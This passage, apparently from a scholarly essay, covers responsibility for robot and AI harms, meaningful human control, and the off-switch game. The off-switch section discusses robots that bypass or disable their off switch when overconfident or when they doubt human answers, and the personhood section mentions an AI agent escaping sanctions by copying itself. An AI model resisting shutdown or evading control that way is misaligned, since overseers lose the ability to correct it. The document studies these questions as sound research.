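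The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable. On his account, people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and they must have had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. The driver had no such opportunity because he could not see the accident coming. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that he had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions against that kind of accident. They apply the point to the head of a research group whose software agent handles her email. The agent might expose a confidential draft in a way that nothing in its record had suggested. She would have had no chance to stop it, but she had set its limits beforehand.

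The argument applies to robots with little change, because the care-home manager decided where the robot could go. Shoemaker might still say that the manager used her earlier opportunity well and so has nothing left to answer for. Kiener's best response is probably to point to the lorry driver who shrugs and drives on. That driver lacks something, even if some people would call it decency rather than responsibility.

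Whether this is fair to the manager depends on what she risks by answering for the robot. In theory she risks little, because she escapes blame if she can show that she took care, whereas under strict liability her care would make no difference. In practice the family may hear an explanation as a confession, and the home's owners may be glad that someone else has come forward. Baum and colleagues accept that luck plays a part and say that any role involves accepting some of it. This seems reasonable for a manager who took the job and could have kept the robot out of the building. It is much harder to defend for a night carer assigned to work with a robot she could not restrict, because she had no real chance to take precautions beforehand.

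Kiener goes further and suggests that once people reliably answer for harm, it is unclear why we would need blame unless their answers reveal a fault. Danaher's work on the wish to punish gives some reason to doubt this. A family that wants a culprit may not accept an honest explanation from a manager who was not at fault.

### Parents, employers and animal owners

People often answer for what others do. The philosopher Trystan Goetze proposed in 2022 that designers of autonomous systems have this kind of vicarious responsibility, based on what Goetze calls moral entanglement. A mother whose son breaks a neighbour's window apologises and pays for the glass even if she watched him carefully, because being his parent ties her to what he does. On this view, an engineer's role ties her to her robot closely enough that she should take responsibility for the harm it does, even when she is not to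 blame.

However, parents are not a very good model for engineers. Sparrow could excuse programmers by comparing them to the parents of grown-up children because children gradually become responsible for themselves, but no present robot does. Engineers can also choose a robot's dispositions, test them in thousands of simulated homes and retrain the robot. Parents can do none of this with a child, so engineers have more to answer for.

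Employers answer for their staff partly because they profit from the work and partly because they direct how it is done. Both reasons apply to a care home that uses a robot. But an employer who answers for a careless carer is answering for the carer's fault, and a robot cannot be careless in a way that deserves blame. So the home must either answer even when no one was at fault, which is strict answerability again, or answer only when a human carer who did the same thing would have been careless.

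The comparison with animals avoids this problem, since a dog can bite someone without being at fault, and its owner still has to answer for keeping it. But a dog's owner can better predict what it will do. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years and have a fair idea of how a frightened one will behave. A breeder also cannot change the temperament of all the dogs he has sold, whereas a robot's manufacturer can do something close to that overnight with a software update. The home may then find that its robot has habits nobody there has seen. Only the manufacturer can answer for the update, though the home can reasonably answer for where it lets the robot go.

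### Many contributors

Kiener argues that when several parties are responsible for an outcome, each is responsible for all of it, not just a share. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. Each assassin is then responsible for the whole death. The same is true if it took both bullets, because there is no such thing as half a death.

He applies this to a self-driving car. Carol's software speeds up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Together, the software and the tyres cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, because even a small contribution is enough to make someone answerable. Their obligations may differ in strength, and it may be right to question one of them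 first. An engineer whose faulty backup system never came into operation does not have to answer for the crash, even if that system would have caused the same crash.

A robot accident, then, usually leaves too many people answerable instead of too few. Engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users may all owe an explanation. Kiener sees a dilemma, since questioning them all is impractical and picking out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Volunteering to take responsibility therefore has a more modest use. It creates no new responsibility, but it allows others to hold the volunteer to account without treating her unfairly. A care home could arrange this before the robot arrives by naming the person residents should approach first. The manufacturer would still be answerable, and Baum and colleagues regard the order of questioning as a manageable governance problem.

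The group itself may also be responsible. A company has procedures for making decisions and can change its policies, so it may be responsible even when no employee is. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, doubt that this helps with machines that learn, arguing that no person or collection of people has enough knowledge and control. That may be true of a particular turn into a particular corridor, but it is less convincing for kinds of risk, because a manufacturer that receives reports from thousands of robots can learn things about wet floors that no individual engineer or care home could.

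Some philosophers would include the robot in the group. On the hybrid view, a carer and a lifting robot form a single collective agent, and the robot bears part of the responsibility for what they do. Together they can do what neither could do alone, and the robot's suggestions may change what the carer decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that artefacts affect which decisions people make and how they make them. Hakli and Mäkelä object that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot be partially responsible either. Influence alone is not enough for responsibility, since a badly placed mirror can affect a driver's decision without sharing the blame.

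### Whether the robot could answer

Philosophers have proposed many requirements for moral agency, including autonomy, consciousness, sensitivity to moral reasons and the capacity for emotion. They disagree about which are necessary, but most think that present robots do not qualify. A care-home robot with a language model could apologise fluently to the man with the broken hip, but its explanation might not match the computation that chose the route. It also would not understand why he was owed an explanation.

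Hakli and Mäkelä think that better technology would not change this. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on her history. If someone secretly gave a woman new values overnight by manipulating her brain, she could reason clearly the next day and act on those values, but she would not be autonomous, because the values bypassed her ability to assess them. Engineers give a robot its values in much the same way, so it would lack the autonomy that responsibility requires even if it had every other capacity.

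One might object that nobody chooses their genes or upbringing. Children gradually come to question what their parents taught them, and this may be how they become autonomous. But then a robot that spent years questioning and revising its original values might also become autonomous, and it is not clear why being made in a factory should permanently rule this out. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä recommend comparing robots with animals, human groups and children, because each comparison yields different arguments about what it takes to bear responsibility.

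The usual alternative, from which Matthias started, treats a robot as a tool for which its operator or maker is responsible. The philosopher David Gunkel calls this the instrumental theory and argues that it becomes harder to sustain when machines act autonomously, learn or take part in social life. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan knew that their Packbot robots could not suffer, but they gave them names and battlefield promotions, and some risked their lives to protect them. Their behaviour shows that a machine can matter to people as more than a tool, but caring about a machine does not make it able to answer for anything.

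### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

Legal responsibility may not require a moral agent. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest that we stop asking whether an AI system really is a person. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers when doing so solves a problem, and they think society can grant each one separately. For example, an AI system could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

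Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from the law of the sea. Ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If no owner appears to defend the ship and settle the claim, the court can sell it to pay the claimant. They have in mind an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and goes on running after its owner dies. If such an agent had to register and hold money or insurance, a court could seize its funds or cancel its registration. They recognise that the agent might escape by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. A robot's body makes escape harder, because a court can impound it as it would a ship, although the same software may still be running in many other robots.

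Critics worry that personhood would shield companies. A manufacturer could make each robot a legal person with a small fund, keep the profits and direct injured people to the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a digital version of the Roman *peculium* for AI agents, which shows how this might work. A *peculium* was a fund that a slave owner could give an enslaved person to trade with, and the owner's liability was limited to the fund's value. If a broken hip costs more than the robot's fund contains, a similar cap would leave the resident to pay the rest.

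The law does not have to include such a cap. *Robot Criminals*, which makes a case for holding some robots criminally liable, argues that this would not absolve their manufacturers, trainers or owners, and might help to identify the people at fault. That is logically right, but prosecutors who already have a defendant may not look very hard for another. At a minimum, a system of robot personhood would need compulsory insurance and full liability for owners. With both in place, personhood would add little for a care-home robot whose owner can be traced. It makes more sense for machines with no traceable owner, but physical robots are unlikely to remain untraceable for long, because someone has to charge, repair and store them.

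### How people divide the blame

Most people seem willing to blame machines even though they have no theory of moral agency. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, cite evidence from Noh that laypeople routinely regard AI systems as moral agents while denying that they are conscious, and that they spread responsibility across the people and machines involved. This lay view is close to the hybrid view that Hakli and Mäkelä reject.

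People judge machines and humans by different standards. Bertram Malle and colleagues (2015) asked people about a dilemma in which someone could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants blamed a robot more than a human for declining to make the sacrifice. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked about cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one of them had made an error, participants put more of the blame on whichever had erred. When both had, they blamed the machine less. In a care home, this tendency could turn the nearest carer into a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a failure she barely controlled.

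The participants in both studies judged strangers in short, invented stories. Their answers are some guide to whom the public will blame after an accident, but they cannot show who deserves the blame.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove that in some cases no division of responsibility could be satisfactory. They model groups in which people and AI agents influence one another, and they are interested in loops that include both. A carer corrects a robot, for instance, the robot changes how it walks, and she reacts to the change. For each type of outcome, someone then has to divide responsibility among all the members of the group, machines included, in line with four axioms:

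1. Attributability: anyone who has a share made a causal difference to the outcome.
2. Foreseeability: no one's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what she did and what she knew at the time.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how much it acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independent its beliefs are of hers. Call the lowest product among the machines in such loops *A*. Under certain assumptions about how the machines choose their actions, they derive that a loop has some outcomes that no member can foresee with a probability above 1 − *A*. The first axiom gives people outside the loop no share because they have no effect on these outcomes. In a loop with *n* members, the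 shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*).

When that total is less than 1, the axioms contradict each other. This happens once *A* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the smallest loop that includes both people and machines. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten.

Suppose a carer and a robot form a loop, and the robot scores 0.8 for acting outside her approval and 0.9 for independent beliefs. Then *A* is 0.72, so each of them can bear at most 28% of the responsibility, and at least 44% belongs to no one. If robots cannot be responsible at all, as most philosophers think, only the carer can bear any responsibility, and her share is still at most 28%. On that assumption, a loop with one human in it leaves some responsibility unassigned at any level of autonomy above zero.

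Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that auditing or transparency can help above the threshold only if it also makes the machines less autonomous. This is partly true by definition, because a tool that shows the carer what the robot believes automatically lowers the robot's autonomy score. They also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, which they say confirms that the model is consistent but not that it describes real systems. In their invented examples, a hospital system falls far below its threshold (0.175 against 0.67) and a financial trading system falls just below (0.62 against 0.67).

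A designer can avoid the problem by removing the loops, so that people review a machine's output and the machine does not adapt to them in the same round of decisions. That could work for software that drafts policies, but it is seldom possible for a robot in a corridor, which has to react to people while they react to it.

A care home would most naturally relax the foreseeability axiom. If a carer props open the door to the wet laundry room, knowing that there is a 5% chance that someone will fall, and someone does, the axiom allows her at most 5% of the responsibility, although she is plainly to blame and no robot was involved. Ordinary moral judgement does not limit a person's responsibility to the probability of the harm, provided she could have foreseen that kind of harm. Under the axiom, unlikely accidents would often leave a shortfall in responsibility, however simple the machine.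 Tibebu and Shemtaga also argue that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold, but they assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, which will often be false for rare accidents.

Completeness is also open to doubt. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that requiring people to allocate only part of the responsibility raises the threshold without removing it. If half were enough, the threshold for a loop of two would rise to 0.75, and the carer and her robot would fall just below it. Kiener makes a more basic objection, that if the manager and the manufacturer each owe the injured man a full answer, their shares have no fixed total to reach. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention that the law can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm, and that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole has to have caused the outcome.

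The cost of treating a broken hip is different because it is a fixed sum that somebody has to divide. But the home and the manufacturer can agree on how to split it in a contract or an insurance policy, even if neither foresees the fall.

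## What makes human control meaningful

Holding someone responsible for a robot's accident is fairer if they had real control over the robot beforehand. A carer in another room with a stop button has some control, and so does a manager who decides where the robot can go. Philosophers and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from a dispute about weapons, for the kind of control that would justify holding someone responsible.

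### A phrase from the weapons debate

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). By 2014 it was central to United Nations talks on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons would mistake civilians for soldiers and, as Sparrow argued, leave no one responsible for the deaths. Others, including the Holy See, thought it wrong in itself to let a machine decide whether a person dies. Requiring meaningful human control seemed to address all these worries, and many states could support it because nobody had defined it precisely.

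The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Its 128 parties met in Geneva in November 2026 but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), so the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. A group of experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, in Japanese). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life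 Institute, a campaign group, called the result "an empty agreement".

### Tracking and tracing

Engineers need a precise definition of meaningful human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is her own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger collapse in the street and know that she ought to help, but be unable to leave the house because her decision process does not respond to that reason. By contrast, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her own process and cannot blame it for the result.

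Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process by which people act. They give two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

1. Tracking: the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. Tracing: at least one person who helps to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame her or react morally in other ways to those effects.

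A system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed, a test that comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Getting the right result is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a care-home robot that never runs a hot bath because the boiler is broken is not tracking the nurses' rule. The response need not be perfectly reliable, and how reliable it must be depends on what the system is for.

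Tracing requires one person to understand both the machine and her own responsibility for it. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that its commanders are responsible for using it well. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In this case, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to help prevent harm as well as find someone to blame, because a person who has both kinds of understanding is able and motivated to prevent it.

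Their wording leaves unclear whether a person must actually understand her responsibility. It requires only that she be in a position to understand it, so a commander who could have learned of her responsibility but never did would pass the test as written. But they also think that control can fail if commanders do not feel that a weapon's actions are theirs.

### With and without an operator

Suppose an operator has to press a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on. She cannot see the target and has a few seconds to act. A human is in the loop, but her presence does not help the system satisfy the tracking condition, because she would press the button even if there were a good reason not to fire. She does not satisfy the tracing condition either, because she does not know what the machine has detected or what it tends to get wrong. Unless someone else in the chain makes up for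 this, the system fails both conditions.

Whether a weapon can be under meaningful human control with no operator at all is more controversial. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, says a human must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argues that this decision is unnecessary if commanders follow procedures such as NATO's for choosing targets and weapons, because they will then send the weapon only where it will behave as they intend.

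Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control a machine from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can obey the law of war in the place where it would be used, whether her staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Even if a rule requires the general to understand all this, she may not.

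A bath is a simpler case. Suppose the nurses set a maximum temperature for each resident and the robot cannot exceed it. The head nurse has tested the limit, knows the sensor can drift and expects families to come to her if something goes wrong. Nobody watches the bath, but if the nurses lowered a resident's limit, his water would be cooler. This could well meet both conditions. A valve fixed by the manufacturer at 38 degrees might prevent as many burns, but it would not change if the nurses decided a resident needed a different temperature.

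Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, the weapon responds to her reasons and she understands what it will do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that she has meaningful control, and that control is why she is clearly guilty.

### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually do things for several reasons at once. A driver who steers right may intend to turn the wheel, leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what a system does. The intention to steer right is proximal because it is simple and close in time to the movement. The plan to get home is more distal because it is further off and contains many smaller intentions. Laws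 and social norms are more distal still, and they usually express other people's reasons as well as the driver's.

A self-driving car can respond well to proximal reasons but badly to distal ones. Baum and colleagues give the example of a car that slows, merges and yields when it should but does not respond to the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla argued in its defence that he had not been monitoring the car and had not reacted to several warnings.

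The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so he controlled it as people control an ordinary car. But he wanted both to hand over the steering and to arrive safely, and Tesla had not designed the car to detect when these two aims conflicted. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that when a driver ignores repeated warnings, a car could slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Such a car would be more automated than the Tesla and also more under the driver's control. Greater autonomy therefore need not reduce human control if the machine responds to the right plan.

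They also sketch a priority rule, under which the car follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their story, Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives home through fog by hand. The car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck she cannot see, then swerves around it. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot and wants to drive on. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on a safety vest and help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

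Lucy's case is easy to accept because the car serves her own plan to get home safely, whereas John's car enforces a duty against his will. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily advocating cars like his, and that a different rule could give more weight to individual freedom. Still, both cars could count as under meaningful human control, so the phrase does not have to mean control by the person in the driver's seat.

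### The same test in a kitchen

Suppose a man in his seventies asks his household robot to clear the kitchen counter. He keeps his pill box there to remind himself to take his evening tablets. The robot puts the box in a cupboard behind the spices, and he forgets the tablets.

The robot responded properly to his proximal reasons. It gripped the box gently, found a space for it and would have stopped if he had told it to. But it did not track his plan to take the tablets. It would have put the box in the same place even if he had finished the course and no longer needed the box, so his plan made no difference to its behaviour.

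One remedy is a robot that recognises medicine and asks before moving it. A cheaper remedy is a tray that the robot never touches. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly propose separate lanes where self-driving cars cannot deal safely with cyclists. The robot needs very little intelligence to leave the tray alone, and the man can change what the robot does by moving the box.

As for tracing, suppose the engineers know that the robot cannot tell a pill box from a tin of mints, but they expect owners to keep important things out of its reach. The man accepts that he is responsible for his own kitchen, but he assumes that a robot that talks so well must know what medicine looks like. Neither he nor the engineers understand both the robot's limits and their own responsibility. The company could correct this by showing him some of the robot's typical mistakes during installation and explaining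 what he has to look after. A disclaimer in the terms of use would not be enough, because he would learn from it that he is responsible but not what could go wrong.

### When people's reasons conflict

Suppose the man's daughter owns the robot and wants its camera on at all hours in case he falls. He wants it off in the evening. A neighbour who comes round to play cards never agreed to be filmed. All three have relevant reasons, and the robot cannot satisfy everyone.

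Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires only that the relevant reasons be human ones. It does not settle whose reasons should prevail, and they accept that people with different values will disagree about which are relevant. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale puts reasons in order, but a distal reason does not always deserve priority. The daughter's long-term plan to keep her father safe is more distal than his wish to turn off the camera tonight, so their sample rule would favour her. But planning further ahead does not give her a right to film him at home. If he has a settled wish for privacy, both reasons are distal and the rule may give no answer.

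One might reply that a definition of control should not have to resolve family disputes. The law or the family has to decide who may switch off the camera, and the tracking test then shows whether the robot follows that decision. This role is limited but useful, because the robot fails the test if the camera keeps recording after someone with the authority to stop it has switched it off, whether or not the decision was a good one.

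### Reasons that hold for everyone

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Similarly, the man in the kitchen may ask for his tablets because he has forgotten that he already took them. He has a motivating reason to take them, but the earlier dose is a normative reason not to.

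Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control must track normative reasons, because the definition of meaningful control relies on theories of personal responsibility, which are also about normative reasons. A manipulated person, for example, still acts on her own beliefs and desires, but she lacks control because she cannot recognise and act on the good reasons that apply to her.

His view seems to imply that the weapon in the unlawful attack is outside the commander's meaningful control, even though she is plainly guilty. The weapon responds to her bad reasons and not to the good reasons against attacking. A defender could answer that control requires only the ability to respond to good reasons, which the commander had but did not use.

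Veluwenkamp's main worry is about who is responsible. According to many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, a fact that makes an outcome better gives everyone a reason to bring it about. A passing stranger then has the same reason as the man's nurse to protect him from a double dose. If the robot withholds the tablets, it tracks a reason that everyone shares, so we cannot use that reason to identify which person is responsible for what the robot does. Veluwenkamp concludes that anyone who uses tracking to assign responsibility has to reject consequentialist theories of this kind.

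Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in a normative agenda apply to the principal who writes it because of the roles she holds. The agenda sets the purposes and limits within which a system must act. The head of a research group has a special reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. She must keep unpublished work confidential because she belongs to an institution that requires it. Even if that rule ultimately rests on reasons everyone has, it enters the agenda through her role. Similarly, a nurse who sets the robot's medication limits has reasons, as this man's nurse, that a stranger lacks.

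This works well for nurses, whose duties are fairly definite, but less well for families. A daughter's role is real but vague, and she may share it with two brothers. Baum and colleagues accept that their reply applies only when a principal has reasons that come with a role. It may be simpler to use tracking only to show that human reasons guide the robot, and to use tracing to identify the responsible person, since tracing already requires a particular person who understands the robot and her own position.

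### Measuring control

Both conditions are hard to measure. Engineers can change the facts in a simulation and see how a robot reacts, but they cannot list every reason that might matter. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to make the conditions more practical by describing four properties of a system under meaningful human control:

1. People have defined the situations in which it may operate, including the moral limits, and have ways to keep it within them.
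2. The people and the system have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation.
3. The people have enough ability and authority to control what happens.
4. Each of the system's actions can be linked to a person who is aware of her responsibility.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested how drivers experience parts of the last three. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car drove at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic on a two-way country road. In every automated trial, the car's planned path led into a motorcyclist, and the driver had to steer away without being warned.

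The experiment compared two ways of sharing control of the steering wheel. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation apply force at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force through the wheel. In traded control, the automation yields completely when the driver pushes hard enough, and begins to take over again about a second after the driver relaxes. Each participant drove once by hand and then four times in each automated mode, in random order.

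The researchers' measurements included how quickly drivers reacted, how hard they turned the wheel, how much they and the automation pushed against each other and how close they came to a collision. After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. At the end, they described good and bad experiences in their own words.

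Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less peak force, intervened more often and kept a larger safety margin, measured as the time left before a collision. Four other predicted differences did not appear. The researchers identified a driver's response differently in the two modes, which may explain some of the gap in reaction times and interventions.

Participants also rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. George and colleagues had not predicted these differences and present them only as leads for future studies. Some drivers complained about abrupt takeovers in traded control, while one said they felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force a move on them.

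The data confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them, although the car was following a path recorded in advance and could not understand any driver. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control.

This result suggests that asking people whether they have control is a poor way to measure it. George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not show that a system meets the conditions. Drivers also felt fairly responsible in both modes, perhaps because the researchers had told them that the system could fail and they would need to intervene. A manufacturer might produce the same feeling with a dashboard warning, even in drivers who could not realistically stay alert. The study used a small sample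 and a simulated road, so it is better evidence about how to test for control than about which kind of steering provides more of it.

### Judgement and command

Liu and Xu note that the United States has criticised "meaningful human control" as subjective and vague. Under its own standard, in a Department of Defense directive updated in 2023, commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander can also exercise judgement before launching a weapon without being able to intervene afterwards.

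This flexibility is obviously useful to armed forces, but it has a drawback. The disarmament researcher Kerstin Vignard describes "judgment" as more passive than "control". A commander may judge correctly that an attack is justified and then be unable to control a weapon that goes wrong. "Appropriate" is also no more precise than "meaningful". The experts in the UN talks now combine judgment and control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

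Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace "control" with "command". They understand control as direct oversight by a person who can intervene, and argue that it wastes the speed of autonomous machines and relies on radio links that an enemy can disrupt. Many Western armies already use what they call mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the limits, and her subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would give orders to machines in the same way.

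They illustrate this with an imagined battle in which a driverless vehicle takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that runs partly under trees. She tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the way around it would add 7%. The vehicle tries to ask her, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. She learns of the detour partway through and approves.

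In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the vehicle set aside a proximal instruction to serve the distal purpose of saving the soldier. That may well have been the right choice, but the commander approved it only after the vehicle had started. If it had driven into an ambush, she would have had to answer for a decision she had meant to make herself. If a machine may exceed a limit whenever its software calculates that the mission requires it, the limit is only as reliable as that calculation. The risk is much greater if the machine is choosing whom to attack.

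Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, a central principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines. A commander can have confidence in how a vehicle behaves, but the vehicle cannot trust the commander. Soldiers may also misread the vehicle's behavior. In one of the paper's examples, a supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its software, and the soldiers could easily take this for affection.

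They hold that a chain of responsibility always exists because people decide to deploy the machine, and that military rules and training can make the unit as a whole accountable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's reply to Roorda also applies here, because a chain of human decisions satisfies the tracing condition only if someone in it understood both the machine and her own responsibility for it. Asaro would object that command also removes the human decision before each attack.

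The two sides agree more than their different terms suggest, because tracking and tracing already allow people to control a machine through limits set in advance. They could still disagree about what the vehicle should do at the fallen tree when it cannot reach the commander.

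## When a robot should defer to a human

The driverless vehicle at the fallen tree could not reach its commander. When a robot can reach a person, it still has to decide whether to let her choose, because she may choose badly. Over the past decade, computer scientists have studied this decision with simple mathematical games. In these games, the robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it does not know exactly what that is.

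### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting immediately represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch. The human knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot does not. Switching off is worth 0.

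For example, a care-home robot is tidying a resident's room and finds a stack of old newspapers. Throwing them out is worth +10 if she wants them gone and −20 if she is saving them. The robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she wants them gone. Its options are then worth:

- Throwing them out: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Leaving them alone: 0
- Asking her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she will stop the robot if she is saving them

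Acting is worth E[U], the action's expected value to the human. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. This is never less than E[U] or 0, so the robot never loses by deferring to her, and it gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad for her. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone even if nobody programmed it to.

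This reasoning works only if her decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would be no evidence about the newspapers, and the robot would do at least as well by choosing for itself.

People also make mistakes. If the resident gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking her is worth 6 − 14e, which is better than leaving the papers alone if e is below 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose the robot has since watched her throw out newspapers for months and is 90% sure that she wants these gone. Throwing them out is then worth 7 and asking is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot should ask only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If it is 99% sure, the limit falls to about 2%. If it is certain, it should act alone if there is any chance that she will answer wrongly.

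The resident is just as reliable in all these cases. Only the robot's confidence has changed, and it may be misplaced. She may have thrown out free advertising papers before, but this stack could contain her late husband's crosswords. A robot that is wrongly sure of itself will ignore the person who could correct it. Because a robot that is too unsure is ineffective, especially if it has many actions to choose from, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent a robot's uncertainty accurately.

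A robot should also ask only when the expected benefit outweighs the annoyance to the resident. If each question causes her 3 units of annoyance, the robot that is 60% sure should still ask, but the robot that is 90% sure should not, even if she always answers correctly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which a "noisily rational" human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U, the action's true value, follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is σ²r − |μ|c. The term r measures how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with U, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain can be negative, as when a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer him an off switch, because the right action is clear and he is unlikely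 to know when to stop the car.

Even a small chance that a human's answer is misleading can make it better for a robot to act without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a software assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes that the booking's value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is reliable. But Alice might be lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

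Designers liked the off-switch game because the robot was supposed to defer even though nobody can write down human values correctly. Neth objects that whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about those values, which may be as hard to get right as the values themselves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a similar criticism by Carey, that a robot with wrong beliefs about a human's values or rationality may still resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit, that a robot able to learn what the human wants in some other way may prefer to disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself.

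### Learning from imperfect orders

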